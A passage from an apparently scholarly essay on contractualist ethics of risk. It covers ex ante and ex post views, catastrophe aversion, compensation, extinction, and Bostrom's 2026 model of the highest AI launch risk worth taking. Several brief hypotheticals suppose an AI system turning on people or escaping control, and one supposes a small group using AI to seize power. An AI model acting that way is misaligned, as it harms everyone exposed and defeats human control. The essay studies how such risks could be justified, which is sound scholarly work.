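| Fire at the ordinary box | 0 | 10 | 9.62 |
| Fire at the 25 heavy boxes | 10 | 9.5 | 9.52 |

The ex ante Pareto principle now favours letting the person in the ordinary box die. Frick's rule gives the same result, because each hostage's complaint against that option is 10 × 1/26, or about 0.38, while her complaint against the other option is 0.5 × 25/26, or about 0.48.

The verdict depends on how many hostages there are. With n heavy boxes, the two complaints are 10/(n + 1) and 0.5n/(n + 1), so the comparison reduces to 10 against 0.5n. The rule requires sparing the person in the ordinary box if there are fewer than 20 others and sacrificing her if there are more, which is exactly what a utilitarian would decide. If the splinters caused only a headache worth 0.001 points, the rule would still require sacrificing her once there were more than 10,000 others. Contractualists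 wanted to save Ann however many people had headaches, but under this rule they may have to let her die if they don't know which patient she is.

Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating", because the number of hostages matters only because it changes each individual's odds. Rüger replies that adding hostages does not make the disfigurement worse for anyone, so it should not affect what the bystander may do to the person in the ordinary box. One could also object that this person is already in that box, so not every hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there. Frick cannot use this objection, because his probabilities depend on the evidence people have.

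Rüger grants that the hostages, if asked, would all want the villain to fire at the ordinary box. If they had actually shouted this through the glass, it would be much harder to say that the bystander wronged the one who died. They would then have given actual consent, whereas Frick's calculation shows only that they have a reason to consent. So the example may show that their agreement matters, rather than that judging by prospects is always wrong.

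Unequal risks raise a different problem. In an example of Frick's, a miner called Gareth is trapped underground and will die unless the company spends all its available money on rescuing him. Spending the money on mine safety instead would reduce the risk of death for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Gareth's complaint is far stronger than any other miner's, so Frick's rule favours the rescue. It would still favour the rescue if there were a million other miners and the safety measures would save 20,000 of them. Frick accepts that this goes too far, which is one reason he lets other moral considerations outweigh the rule.

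Rüger doubts that ex post contractualists must abandon Gareth even in the small mine. He calculates only about a 60% chance that rescuing Gareth would lead to the deaths of at least two other people, and he thinks an ex post view can take this uncertainty into account. Joe Horton proposed a similar account in 2017. Rüger also objects that a theory is hard to test if its defenders appeal to total well-being whenever the theory gives the wrong answer. That appeal would not help with the glass boxes anyway, because total well-being is also higher if the person in the ordinary box dies.

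### Fates already settled

In 2015, Michael Otsuka, another defender of the ex post view, constructed a series of cases in which a tiny risk to each person adds up to a death. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells and extends them. In *Dust*, a comet carries a pathogen that will kill millions unless the government acts. If the government stops it one way, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, will lose a leg. The other way will release dust over California's 40 million people and kill exactly one, who has a rare genetic predisposition.

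Most people would sacrifice Bob's leg to save a Californian's life. On the scale used for the vaccines, however, each Californian's expected loss is only 10 ÷ 40,000,000, or 0.00000025 points, which is less than the loss of a leg. Following Frick's rule therefore means saving Bob's leg and letting a Californian die.

Adding up the Californians' complaints could give the intuitive answer, but the same method would leave the worker at the television station in pain so that viewers could watch the football. Otsuka distinguishes the two cases because a single Californian will suffer the whole death that the small risks add up to, whereas nobody suffers the viewers' combined annoyance.

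*Wheel* is the same except that a giant roulette wheel over California will release a ball that kills one person, and nothing settles in advance where it will fall. Otsuka would still sacrifice Bob's leg. Steuwer disagrees, because he thinks contractualists should discount complaints for real chance but not for ignorance. Before a coin toss, there is a real 50% chance of heads. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the result is settled, and a probability of 50% only reflects what people don't know.

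Steuwer supports this by imagining how the president might justify each decision to its victim. In *Dust*, the president can say "to the Californian with the genetic predisposition, whoever you are", and is then addressing one living person who is certain to die, even though nobody knows her name. In *Wheel*, the president can speak to "whoever the ball will hit", but no particular person yet fits that description. Contractualists want to justify their actions to each person separately, so Steuwer argues that the first victim has a full complaint and the second does not.

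This would answer several of the objections. The person in the ordinary glass box is already there, so opaque glass does not weaken her complaint. The 1,000 children whose test results the doctors lost also have full complaints. It also helps with Mahtani's puzzle about names. A doctor may describe a patient as "the one who has disease X", because that is already settled, but not as "Ms Unlucky" before she tosses the coin.

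Steuwer's view also has odd consequences. It allows doctors to discount a vaccine's risk if the vaccine kills one child in a million through a random mutation, but not if it kills as many because of a rare gene, even when doctors cannot identify the children who have the gene. Steuwer accepts this because he thinks a child who had a good chance of surviving has a weaker complaint than one who had none, but a grieving parent may see little difference. Doctors who know only the death rate would also have to estimate whether a mutation or a gene was responsible before they could tell how strong the complaints were.

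Another worry is that the laws of physics may determine everything in advance, in which case chance does not exist. Steuwer replies that chance can exist at the level at which people act. Even if the exact force of a toss determines how a coin lands, nobody can choose that exact force. People can choose only whether to toss the coin, and nothing at that level determines the result.

Steuwer uses a story from Anatol Rapoport, which may not be true, to show why it matters whether people's fates are already settled. During the Second World War, pilots at an air base in the Pacific had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Half of them could have done the same work by carrying more bombs and too little fuel to return. The other half would have stayed behind, so each pilot's chance of survival would have doubled. The base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the plan would have been just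 as wrong if all the pilots had boarded planes without knowing which carried the bombs.

A fair lottery to select the pilots would have given each of them a real 50% chance of surviving, which is better than one in four. To reject the plan, Steuwer therefore needs Frick's decomposition test, which requires that the order to take off be justifiable to pilots who are by then certain to die. It isn't. But if one button both selected the pilots at random and launched their planes, nobody would have to act after the selection, so the plan would seem to pass the test. It is hard to believe that the button makes the plan acceptable. Kerah Gordon-Solmon has also proposed a solution to the problem of risk, which Queen's University, where she works, describes as drawing out the core thoughts behind contractualism.

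The distinction between chance and ignorance also affects hypothetical consent. Steuwer thinks such consent counts if people would still accept the risk after learning every settled fact, but not if they would accept it only because they lack information about themselves. A developer that released an AI system might say that everyone would accept the risk. But if the system's design has already settled whether it will turn on people, their consent would depend on ignorance.

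### Harm suffered and danger endured

Suikkanen combines the ex ante and ex post views. On his account, people judge a policy after its results are known, and nobody discounts the complaint of someone who has died. But people can also complain about the danger they faced. If a man plays Russian roulette with a gun pointed at Smith, Smith has a complaint even if the gun does not fire. If it does fire, Smith can object to both the shooting and the risk.

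Suikkanen does not say exactly how much the danger should count. In a simple version of his view, the strength of a complaint could be

harm suffered + k × expected harm,

where k is the weight given to having been at risk. In Mass Vaccination, a child whose leg Vaccine 1 paralyses has a complaint of 2 + 1.998k. A child who dies after getting Vaccine 2 has a complaint of 8 + 0.008k. The doctors should make Vaccine 2 if k is more than about 3.

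If k is 4, the complaint against Vaccine 1 is almost 10 and the complaint against Vaccine 2 is slightly over 8. In the opaque boxes case, the person who would die has a complaint of about 11.5, while nobody who would be disfigured has one above 2.5, so the bystander should save the life. Adding more hostages would not change this. The doctors would also stop preferring Vaccine 2 once its failure rate reached 5%, which seems more sensible than the 20% that Frick's rule allows. In these examples, the combined view does better than either of the views it combines.

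It is hard to explain why k should be so large. A point of expected harm would have to count for more than three times as much as a point of actual harm, although most people would much rather be in danger than come to harm. A child who is certain to lose the use of a leg would also have two complaints, one about the paralysis and one about the "risk" of paralysis. Suikkanen can reply that he is judging general principles, under which people face many similar dangers over a lifetime. But he also argues that some version of his view will give the right answers in these cases, whatever they are. That makes it hard to find a counterexample to the view or to use it to work out the right answers.

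He uses both kinds of complaint to explain the mining cases. If the company leaves Gareth to die, Gareth can object that people broke their assurance to help one another in an emergency. Because of this extra complaint, the company should save him when there are 100 other miners. When there are a million, always paying for such rescues exposes everyone to much more danger, and a miner who later dies can object to that danger as well as to his death.

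Suikkanen also draws on Sune Holm, who defended the ex post view in 2018. To the objection that this view would forbid flying, Holm replies by pointing out that such activities also save lives. If so, a ban would have victims too, and they could object as strongly as the victims of a crash. This reply works well for ambulances and building sites, but less well for holiday flights, which mostly give small pleasures to many people.

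Otsuka and Holm both defend the claim, which Frick found odd, that it matters whether somebody is certain to die. An ex post contractualist can explain why it matters without saying that certainty strengthens anyone's complaint. The dead child's complaint is strong because she died, and the certainty only lets the doctors know in advance that someone will have such a complaint.

### Cautious people and gamblers

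Frick's rule multiplies a loss by its probability in the same way for everyone. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that people differ in how much risk they are willing to take, so some could reasonably reject the level of risk such a rule allows. Scharding therefore adjusts contractualism to account for individual risk preferences of the kind the philosopher Lara Buchak discusses.

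Buchak's approach gives a gamble with one good and one bad result the value

bad result + r(p) × (good result − bad result),

where p is the probability of the good result and r reflects the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) equals p, this is ordinary expected value. If r(p) equals p², the person is cautious. For example, she treats a 90% chance of a good result as if it were 81%. Such a parent would still choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1 if its failure rate were 1 in 1,000. She would refuse it at any rate above about 11%, whereas a parent who used expected value would accept anything below 20%. They may agree completely about how bad death and paralysis are, and neither need be irrational.

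The doctors then have to decide whose attitude to risk to use. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma (2022) asks whether someone who chooses for another person may adopt any reasonable attitude, must adopt a particular one, or must defer to that person's attitude. If the doctors have to defer, they need to find out how cautious people are, most obviously by asking them. Asking someone about her attitude to risk is not the same as asking her permission, but it does mean that experts cannot complete the calculation without her, even if they agree on every probability.

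When people's attitudes to risk differ, giving everyone what they prefer can also lead to a strange result. Suppose Alice is cautious, Belinda likes to gamble, and a fair coin toss will determine what they get.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First option | Alice 5, Belinda 10 | Alice 5, Belinda 0 |
| Second option | Alice 10.1, Belinda 5.1 | Alice 0.1, Belinda 5.1 |

The first option gives Alice 5 for certain, and gives Belinda 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Both women may prefer this option, because Alice gets a sure thing and Belinda gets a gamble. But the second option gives one woman 10.1 and the other 5.1 if the coin lands heads, and 5.1 and 0.1 if it lands tails. Anyone who doesn't mind which woman gets which amount therefore knows that the first option will turn out worse.

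Simon Blessenohl argues that this kind of case forces a choice between an option that everyone likes less and one that is sure to turn out worse. Cibinel (2022), in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, argues that an account based on complaints offers a way out. A contractualist has some reason to choose the option that is sure to turn out worse, because neither Alice nor Belinda would want to swap it for the other before the toss, and "the better-off woman" is not a third person with a complaint of her own. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle favours the other option if the person choosing treats the two women impartially, since full information could not change that person's ranking. Alice and Belinda's unanimity conflicts with an impartial ranking of the outcomes even though they agree on the odds, unlike the duellists in the discussion of spurious unanimity, who agreed because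 they disagreed about the odds.

### One expected death

Ex post contractualists also have to deal with risks that may harm nobody. In *Guns*, another of Otsuka's cases, the system that destroys the comet also aims a separate gun at every Californian. Each gun has a 1 in 40 million chance of firing. The expected number of deaths is one, as in *Wheel*, but the chance of at least one death is only 63%. The chance of at least two deaths is 26%, and the chance of at least three is 8%.

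Steuwer thinks an ex post contractualist should discount the complaint of "the worst-off Californian" to 63% of full strength, that of the second worst-off to 26%, and so on. He also thinks she should treat *Guns* and *Wheel* alike, because both involve one expected death and each death is equally bad for the person who dies. He calls this *equal treatment for equal statistical loss*. It would be arbitrary to count the victim's complaint only when a death is certain. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people dies, and nobody dies if the coin lands on its edge. The tiny chance of it landing on its edge should not make the gamble acceptable.

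He then adds a case in which these two requirements conflict. In *Gas*, the government destroys the comet by releasing a gas that has a 1 in 40 million chance of becoming toxic and killing everyone in California. The expected number of deaths is again one, but the worst-off Californian now has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, as does everyone else. If ex post contractualists discount these complaints, they must allow the government to use the gas to save Bob's leg, although they would not allow it to use the wheel. If they add the tiny complaints together, it is hard to see why they should not also add up the football fans' complaints.

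Ex post contractualism may also give different verdicts depending on the size of the group. Suppose polluted water will make every Californian lose a little finger, and a chemical that prevents this has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing each person who drinks it. In Santa Barbara County, with 450,000 residents, there is about a 1% chance that somebody will die, so an ex post contractualist might allow the chemical. Every other county of that size could reason in the same way. But if the state decides for everyone, the chance of at least one death is 63%, and the contractualist may have to forbid it. Each resident's risk is the same whichever government decides, so Steuwer asks who could have a complaint against the state that they did not have against their county.

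The dispute continued in 2025, when Rüger published a survey, *Contractualism and Risk*, in *Philosophy Compass*. That December, Zameska (2025) defended the ex post view in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* by giving up the requirement that Steuwer had used against it. Zameska argues that contractualism concerns relations between actual people. In *Wheel*, someone is certain to die, so that person's complaint takes priority, whereas in *Guns* there may be no such person. Equal numbers of expected deaths can therefore call for different treatment.

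This makes the ex post view more consistent, but it brings back the problem of the coin that might land on its edge. Zameska suggests that ex post contractualists could discount complaints in their own way. An important question is whether this would prevent a sudden change between certainty and near-certainty. Such discounting would also make the two sides more alike, since both would sometimes discount a death because it might not happen.

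In *Gas*, everybody in California lives or dies together, so the worst-off person's chance of dying is the same as anyone else's. Judging by named people's prospects therefore gives the same result as judging by the possible outcomes for whoever ends up worst off.

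## Risks in which everyone may die together

The gas in Steuwer's last example would kill all Californians or none of them, and AI could likewise kill everyone in the world or no one. Cases such as Mass Vaccination are a poor guide to such a risk because some people die in them while others live.

Suppose eight billion people each have a well-being of 9. A new technology would raise it to 10 but give each of them a 1% chance of dying. If the risk is *scattered*, one person's death makes nobody else's more likely, so about 80 million people will die. If the risk is *shared*, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 99% chance that nobody does.

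| | Scattered risk | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's expected well-being | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Strongest complaint against using the technology | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Strongest complaint against doing without it | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Expected number of deaths | 80 million | 80 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically zero | 99% |
| Chance that everybody dies | practically zero | 1% |

Frick's rule permits the technology in both versions and gives no reason to prefer either. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) point out that any theory that considers only people's expected well-being is "catastrophe neutral" in this way. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed sum of money, is too.

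Many people think this leaves something out. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a government can remove three dangers. One will certainly kill 200 people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the last has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million, about two thirds of the population of the United States. Each danger has an expected death toll of 200. Sunstein would deal with the last danger first, because he thinks losing 200 million people is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

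### No hidden victims

The full-information argument says that one should choose now whatever one would certainly choose if one knew the outcome, and it counts against the scattered risk. The decision maker knows that about 80 million people will lose 9 points each and that nobody will gain more than 1. If a contractualist knew who the 80 million were, she would refuse the risk for their sake, so she should refuse it now.

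The argument from full information doesn't settle whether to take the shared risk, because what someone would choose with full information depends on whether the technology will work. If it works, nobody has a complaint against it. If everyone dies, everyone has a complaint, but nobody has gained at anyone else's expense. Mahtani's puzzle about names also disappears. Two of the main objections to judging policies ex ante are therefore weakest when all of humanity is at risk.

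The remaining test is easy to pass. The technology improves everyone's prospects as long as 10 × (1 − p) is greater than 9, where p is the chance that everyone dies. A gain of one point would therefore justify any risk of extinction below 10%. Hubinger's estimate for the next decade was above 10%, so the technology would fail on these figures, but somebody slightly more optimistic could approve it. Yet a moderate improvement in people's lives hardly seems to justify a 9% chance of killing them all. Perhaps 9 is too low a value for life as it is now, or perhaps people should be much more cautious than the expected-value calculation implies. On either explanation, the fact that everyone would die *together* has no special importance.

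### Restricting the principle to equal risks

The economist Marc Fleurbaey thinks it has no special importance. In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009, final version 2010), he tried to combine a concern for equality with respect for people's prospects. He rejected the full ex ante Pareto principle partly because of an example about the climate. Suppose climate change will either benefit the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse. Everyone's expected well-being may stay the same, so an ex ante egalitarian sees no harm in the change, although both outcomes make the world far more unequal.

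He therefore kept the principle only for cases in which everyone ends up equally well off in every scenario. In those cases, a risk that gives everyone higher expected well-being is better, because the population is like one person deciding whether to gamble. He combined this with a condition called dominance, under which a policy that is sure to turn out better than another counts as better.

These conditions, together with the ordinary Pareto principle for choices without risk, lead to a definite procedure. For each scenario, find the level of well-being that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Then average these levels, weighting each by its probability. One version of the formula for the equal level is

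e = φ⁻¹[(φ(w₁) + φ(w₂) + … + φ(wₙ)) / n],

where φ is a function, such as the square root, that gives extra weight to people who are badly off.

The scattered risk leaves 99% of people at 10 and 1% at 0. If φ is the square root, this is as good as everyone having (0.99 × √10)², or about 9.8. The shared risk has a value of 0.99 × 10, or 9.9. Both figures are above 9, so the technology is worth using. If φ is the eleventh root, which reflects a much stronger dislike of inequality, the value of the scattered risk drops to about 8.95, and the technology is no longer worth using in that version. The value of the shared risk stays at 9.9 whatever φ is, because that risk never makes one person worse off than another.

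A government that followed this procedure would give higher priority to preventing the scattered risk than the shared one. Fleurbaey reaches the same conclusion about a hazard that threatens two people. He considers prevention most urgent if the hazard will kill exactly one of them, less urgent if their risks are independent, and least urgent if they will live or die together. He admits that putting the shared risk last seems less intuitive, but points out that a shared risk gives the best chance that nobody dies. He thinks people fear a disaster that hits everyone because it might prevent later generations from existing. He sees no such side effect in his own calculation, because its population is already supposed to include future people.

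That reply doesn't work for extinction. His model assumes that the same people exist in every scenario and that only their well-being varies. But if everyone dies next year, the people who would have been born later will never exist.

### Fair risks and large disasters

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney, who studied how to make decisions about risk, proved that avoiding catastrophes can conflict with sharing risks fairly. Suppose Alice and Belinda have to bear a total risk of 2%. If Alice bears all of it, there is a 2% chance of one death and no chance of two. If each bears an independent risk of 1%, the chance that both die is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, and the chance that exactly one dies falls to 1.98%. Let d(1) be how bad one death is and d(2) how bad two are. Sharing the risk changes the expected badness by

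0.0001 × [d(2) − 2 × d(1)].

Someone who judges by the number of deaths alone can therefore prefer the fairer arrangement only if she thinks two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes thinks they are more than twice as bad, so she should prefer to put the whole risk on Alice.

A follower of Diamond could avoid part of this conflict by valuing fair chances separately from the number of deaths. Keeney's result also assumes that individual risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) points this out and extends the result to dependent risks. The assumption matters here because everyone bears a 1% risk in both the scattered and the shared case, so someone who prefers the scattered risk because it spares humanity does not have to treat anyone less fairly beforehand.

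It is not clear that people dislike simultaneous deaths in general. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which is defective. He thought they should all take the same plane, since each person's risk is the same either way and almost certainly none of them would have to mourn the others. By contrast, the President and Vice President of the United States travel separately so that somebody is left to govern.

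Survey results mostly support Schelling's view. When researchers asked 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and only 20% thought the reverse. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982) is an exception. In it, Hammerton and colleagues tested Keeney's idea by asking people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1% risk for each member, which has about a 26% chance of killing two or more. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death, but in a later study 42 out of 53 preferred the independent risks. Rheinberger and Treich note that answers also vary with the wording of the question, and few of the surveys concern more than 1,000 deaths. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about extinction, but they suggest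 that the worry about it does not come from a general dislike of people dying at the same time. Unlike extinction, an accident that kills 30 passengers leaves almost everything they cared about outside their families intact.

### Losers in every scenario

A real technology is unlikely to treat everybody as equally as the shared risk does. Suppose there is still a 1% chance that everyone dies. If the technology works, however, seven billion people will rise to 10, while the other billion will lose their livelihoods and fall to 6, and nobody can tell in advance who will be in which group. Each person's expected well-being is

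0.99 × (7/8 × 10 + 1/8 × 6) ≈ 9.41.

This is still more than 9, so the full ex ante Pareto principle favours the technology. But now at least a billion people will lose 3 points or more in every scenario, while nobody can gain more than 1. A contractualist with full information would refuse the technology whichever scenario was going to occur, so the full-information argument applies at full strength.

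The same happens if the technology works but some people die. A powerful AI system that never escapes control may still cause fatal accidents or help a murderer. If such deaths are practically certain, the policy combines a shared risk with a scattered one. Pointing out that an extinction risk falls equally on everyone does not justify the scattered deaths. A developer might reply, as Holm does about flying, that a ban would have victims too. That may be a good reply, but it depends on how many people the technology will save and who they are.

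Whether anyone survives the catastrophe itself matters less. Suppose that in the 1% scenario, a small group uses AI to seize power and disempower everyone else. People's fates then differ, so Fleurbaey's restricted principle no longer applies, and the victims can point to people who gained at their expense. But the verdict under full information still depends on which scenario occurs, because everyone is better off in the other 99% of cases.

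Even if a catastrophe would kill everyone, people may also know in advance that they will gain less from AI than others. An old person may have more to gain from a cure for ageing than a child does, and Jeb may want nothing that AI could offer. He would then face a 1% chance of death with no chance of benefit.

One might hope to extend the restricted principle to cases in which some people share a risk and the rest are unaffected. Fleurbaey shows that even this small extension is incompatible with caring about equality. A version of his example has three options, each of which depends on a coin toss:

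| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gambles | Alice 2, Belinda 2 | Alice 2, Belinda 2 |
| Alice gambles alone | Alice 4.01, Belinda 2 | Alice 0.01, Belinda 2 |
| They share a gamble | Alice 2.99, Belinda 2.99 | Alice 0.99, Belinda 0.99 |

If Alice gambles alone, her expected well-being rises from 2 to 2.01 and Belinda's stays the same, so under the extended principle this is better than not gambling. Sharing a gamble lowers both women's expected well-being to 1.99, so it is worse than not gambling. Alice should therefore gamble alone rather than share. Yet someone who cares enough about equality will think the shared gamble turns out better whichever way the coin lands, which by dominance makes sharing the better choice. To avoid this contradiction without giving up dominance, that person must either give up the extended principle or stop caring about equality.

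This matters because people who have already died are in Belinda's position. Nothing that happens now can change how well their lives went. If their well-being counts, no risk falls equally on everyone, and a decision about AI could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Fleurbaey replies that comparing future people with past ones is less strange than it sounds. His approach gives future people a reason for caution only if they might be worse off than their ancestors, which resembles familiar ideas about sustainability. A child killed in an AI catastrophe could well be worse off than many people in the past.

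### Nobody left to compensate

Nozick thought that compensation could sometimes make it permissible to harm people who had not agreed. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why victims should receive it. In his version of Jeb's story, Jeb had a one in a million chance of losing an arm to falling debris, he loses it, and $500,000 would fully compensate him. An airline could promise $500,000 to anyone it injures. Or it could pay everyone who lives under a flight path 50 cents in advance and give nothing more to those it injures. Each scheme has an expected value of 50 cents per person, so someone who judges by expected value has no reason to prefer the first. If the airline raises the advance payment to a dollar, she must prefer the second. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost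 his arm, that he has already been paid his dollar.

An ex ante contractualist can reply that people are cautious and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would change their minds. The ex ante contractualist can also say that people have a duty to help Jeb because he is injured. But if that duty is generous enough to make up for his loss, an ex post contractualist can also appeal to it to permit air travel, so the ex ante view would lose its advantage of being less restrictive.

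If a disaster kills only some people, the survivors could at least support the victims' children. After extinction nobody could pay or receive compensation, so a developer would have to compensate people in advance. Rheinberger and Treich report that the US Environmental Protection Agency used a value of about $8 million for each death prevented. At that rate, a 1% risk of death would cost $80,000 per person, or $640 trillion for eight billion people, which is several times what the world produces in a year. This estimate is crude because such values come from people in a rich country facing much smaller risks. The developer will probably say that the technology's benefits are the compensation, but then those benefits have to be large enough for each person.

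Endörfer prefers the ex post view, on which compensation reduces the victim's actual loss. No payment can make up for death, so he thinks people should usually give up an activity that is nearly certain to kill someone, unless those who would lose it have something comparable at stake. If it is not nearly certain that anyone will die, he allows ex post contractualists to discount the harm. He is writing about routine risks such as air travel. Extending his view to extinction has the odd consequence that a contractualist could forbid a technology that was sure to kill one stranger, yet permit one with a 1% chance of killing everybody.

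### One risk from many developers

In the cases discussed so far, a single decision maker imposes the whole risk. In *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk*, published online in 2016, Aaron James considered dangers that many people create together, such as financial crises and climate change. Gregory Keating explains in *Is Systemic Risk Special?*, a 2017 review on the legal scholarship website Jotwell, that no single person's contribution to such a danger has to be objectionable.

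AI could create this kind of danger. Suppose 20 companies each release a system with a 0.05% chance of killing everyone. Together they create a risk of almost exactly 1%. The complaint against any one company, though, is only 9 × 0.0005, or 0.0045, which the benefits of its product can easily outweigh. But if the 20 products do much the same thing, people bear 20 risks for roughly the benefit of one product. Applying Frick's test to each company separately would miss this, so somebody has to apply it to all of them together.

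*Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017), a reply to James, says he thinks fairness requires reasonably available precautions that let each person who bears the risk expect to benefit on balance. This is stricter than Frick's rule, under which it is enough that a traveller would lose more than Jeb does.

James also argues that exposing people to a systemic risk can wrong them even if no harm follows. His main examples are financial risks that fall on vulnerable people while others take most of the benefits, which he thinks treats the people at risk as worth less. Keating compares it to living where pollution causes cancer and residents know they have escaped only when they die of something else. If this is right, a developer that took a large risk with everyone's lives could not clear itself by pointing out that nothing went wrong. The argument is strongest when the benefits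 go mainly to people who are not at risk, and weaker when everyone shares the risks and benefits.

### People who would never be born

The most obvious difference between the scattered and shared risks is that humanity continues if 80 million people die, but there are no later generations if everyone does. Derek Parfit thought that killing everyone would be much worse than killing 99% of people, and that this difference was greater than the difference between killing 99% and peace. Contractualists have trouble agreeing, because in their view each complaint has to belong to somebody, and the extra loss consists mainly of the lives of people who will never exist.

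In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would cause living people pain or early death, and it could cause them psychological trauma. She argued that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because someone who never exists has no point of view from which to reject a principle, and the loss of civilisation matters only if it is a loss *to* someone.

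If she is right, then in a sudden, unforeseen catastrophe each person's main complaint would be about their own death, and it would be no stronger than the complaint of someone who died in the scattered disaster. If people saw the catastrophe coming, they would have other complaints too, since parents would fear for their children and many people would lose hope for projects they had expected others to continue. But these complaints belong to living people and may be small compared with the loss of their own lives.

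The conclusion that people who would never exist have no complaint against extinction is of little use to developers. By the same reasoning, those people have no complaint against a delay in AI, so a developer who leaves them out when counting the risks must also leave them out when counting the benefits.

People who will exist whatever the developer does are different, because they can be made better or worse off. Emma Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that even their complaints may carry little weight for anyone who refuses to add complaints together. Present actions usually make only a tiny difference to the prospects of any particular person in the distant future. The great number of such people would make up for this in a utilitarian calculation, but not when complaints are compared one at a time.

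Frick thinks that more matters morally than individuals' complaints. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argued that humanity's survival is valuable for its own sake, apart from the well-being of the people who would live. This value could explain why a shared 1% risk is worse than a scattered one, and it fits his view that contractualism describes only one kind of moral consideration. But if survival has this value, a developer who could justify the shared risk to every living person would still not have shown that taking it was right.

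## Bostrom's 2026 calculation for people alive today

If only living people have complaints, a developer must show each of them that the chance of a better life is worth the risk of an early death. Bostrom's February 2026 working paper provides the fullest set of estimates for making that case. It takes a "person-affecting" perspective, counting only the interests of people who already exist, and measures those interests mainly in expected years of life.

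Most of the paper works with averages over the world's population rather than with each person's prospects, so it is not a contractualist analysis. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. He told readers online that he would not endorse the person-affecting perspective all things considered, and that it may be one component of a more complex view.

### The highest risk worth taking

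The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence with the right aims would end ageing, so everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

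Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises the average person's life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general formula uses yearly death rates, m₀ without superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch. It also allows life to become better as well as longer, with q₀ and q₁ standing for the quality of a year before and after. Life expectancy is 1 divided by the death rate, so the average person gains from a launch if

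x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If success added only 20 years and life got no better, m₁ would be 1/60 and the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life also became twice as good, the threshold would be 67%.

These are break-even points, and a launch near them looks like a terrible bargain. At a 96% risk, a launch would kill everyone in 24 cases out of 25, but raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Bostrom has said that calling a 97% risk acceptable on the basis of this model would be highly misleading, because the model leaves out, among other things, how people differ and how much they value very long lives.

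The model is also "catastrophe neutral". In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill a random 97% of people would then be as good as one with a 97% chance of killing everybody. When a reader objected, Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology progress, and that a lottery would leave people with radically unequal outcomes. Both replies are reasonable, but neither relies on anything in the model. An ex post contractualist would make the second argument against a scattered risk.

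### Choosing a date

Superintelligence may become safer if developers wait. Suppose that safety research cuts the risk by a tenth of its current level every year. Let p be the current risk and r the rate at which it falls, here about 0.105. Someone who waits a year has a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, which costs her a long life only if the launch would have succeeded. In return, the risk falls by about r × p, and she gets another ordinary year, which is worth m₁, or 1/1,400, of a successful launch. The best moment to launch is when the cost equals the benefits:

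m₀ × (1 − p) = r × p + m₁, which gives p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

With these figures, p is about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, the average person does best to wait 9.4 years for it to fall to that level. If it starts below 19%, she should want an immediate launch.

Launching early makes sense if the risk falls either very quickly or very slowly. If it starts at 50% and halves every year, the wait should be only 3.9 years. If it falls by 1% a year, waiting reduces it so little that the average person should accept the 50% risk at once.

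Bostrom then changes his assumption about how people value the years they gain. The delays in the table below are from his paper and assume that the risk falls by 10% a year. The thresholds in the first column follow from his formulas.

| | Highest tolerable risk if safety never improves | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% | Best delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
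| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| As above, and life becomes twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| As above, and people dislike risk | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years lowers the threshold sharply. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the one people already have. The 97% figure therefore depends on the assumption that a year of life in the 31st century matters as much to a person now as next year does.

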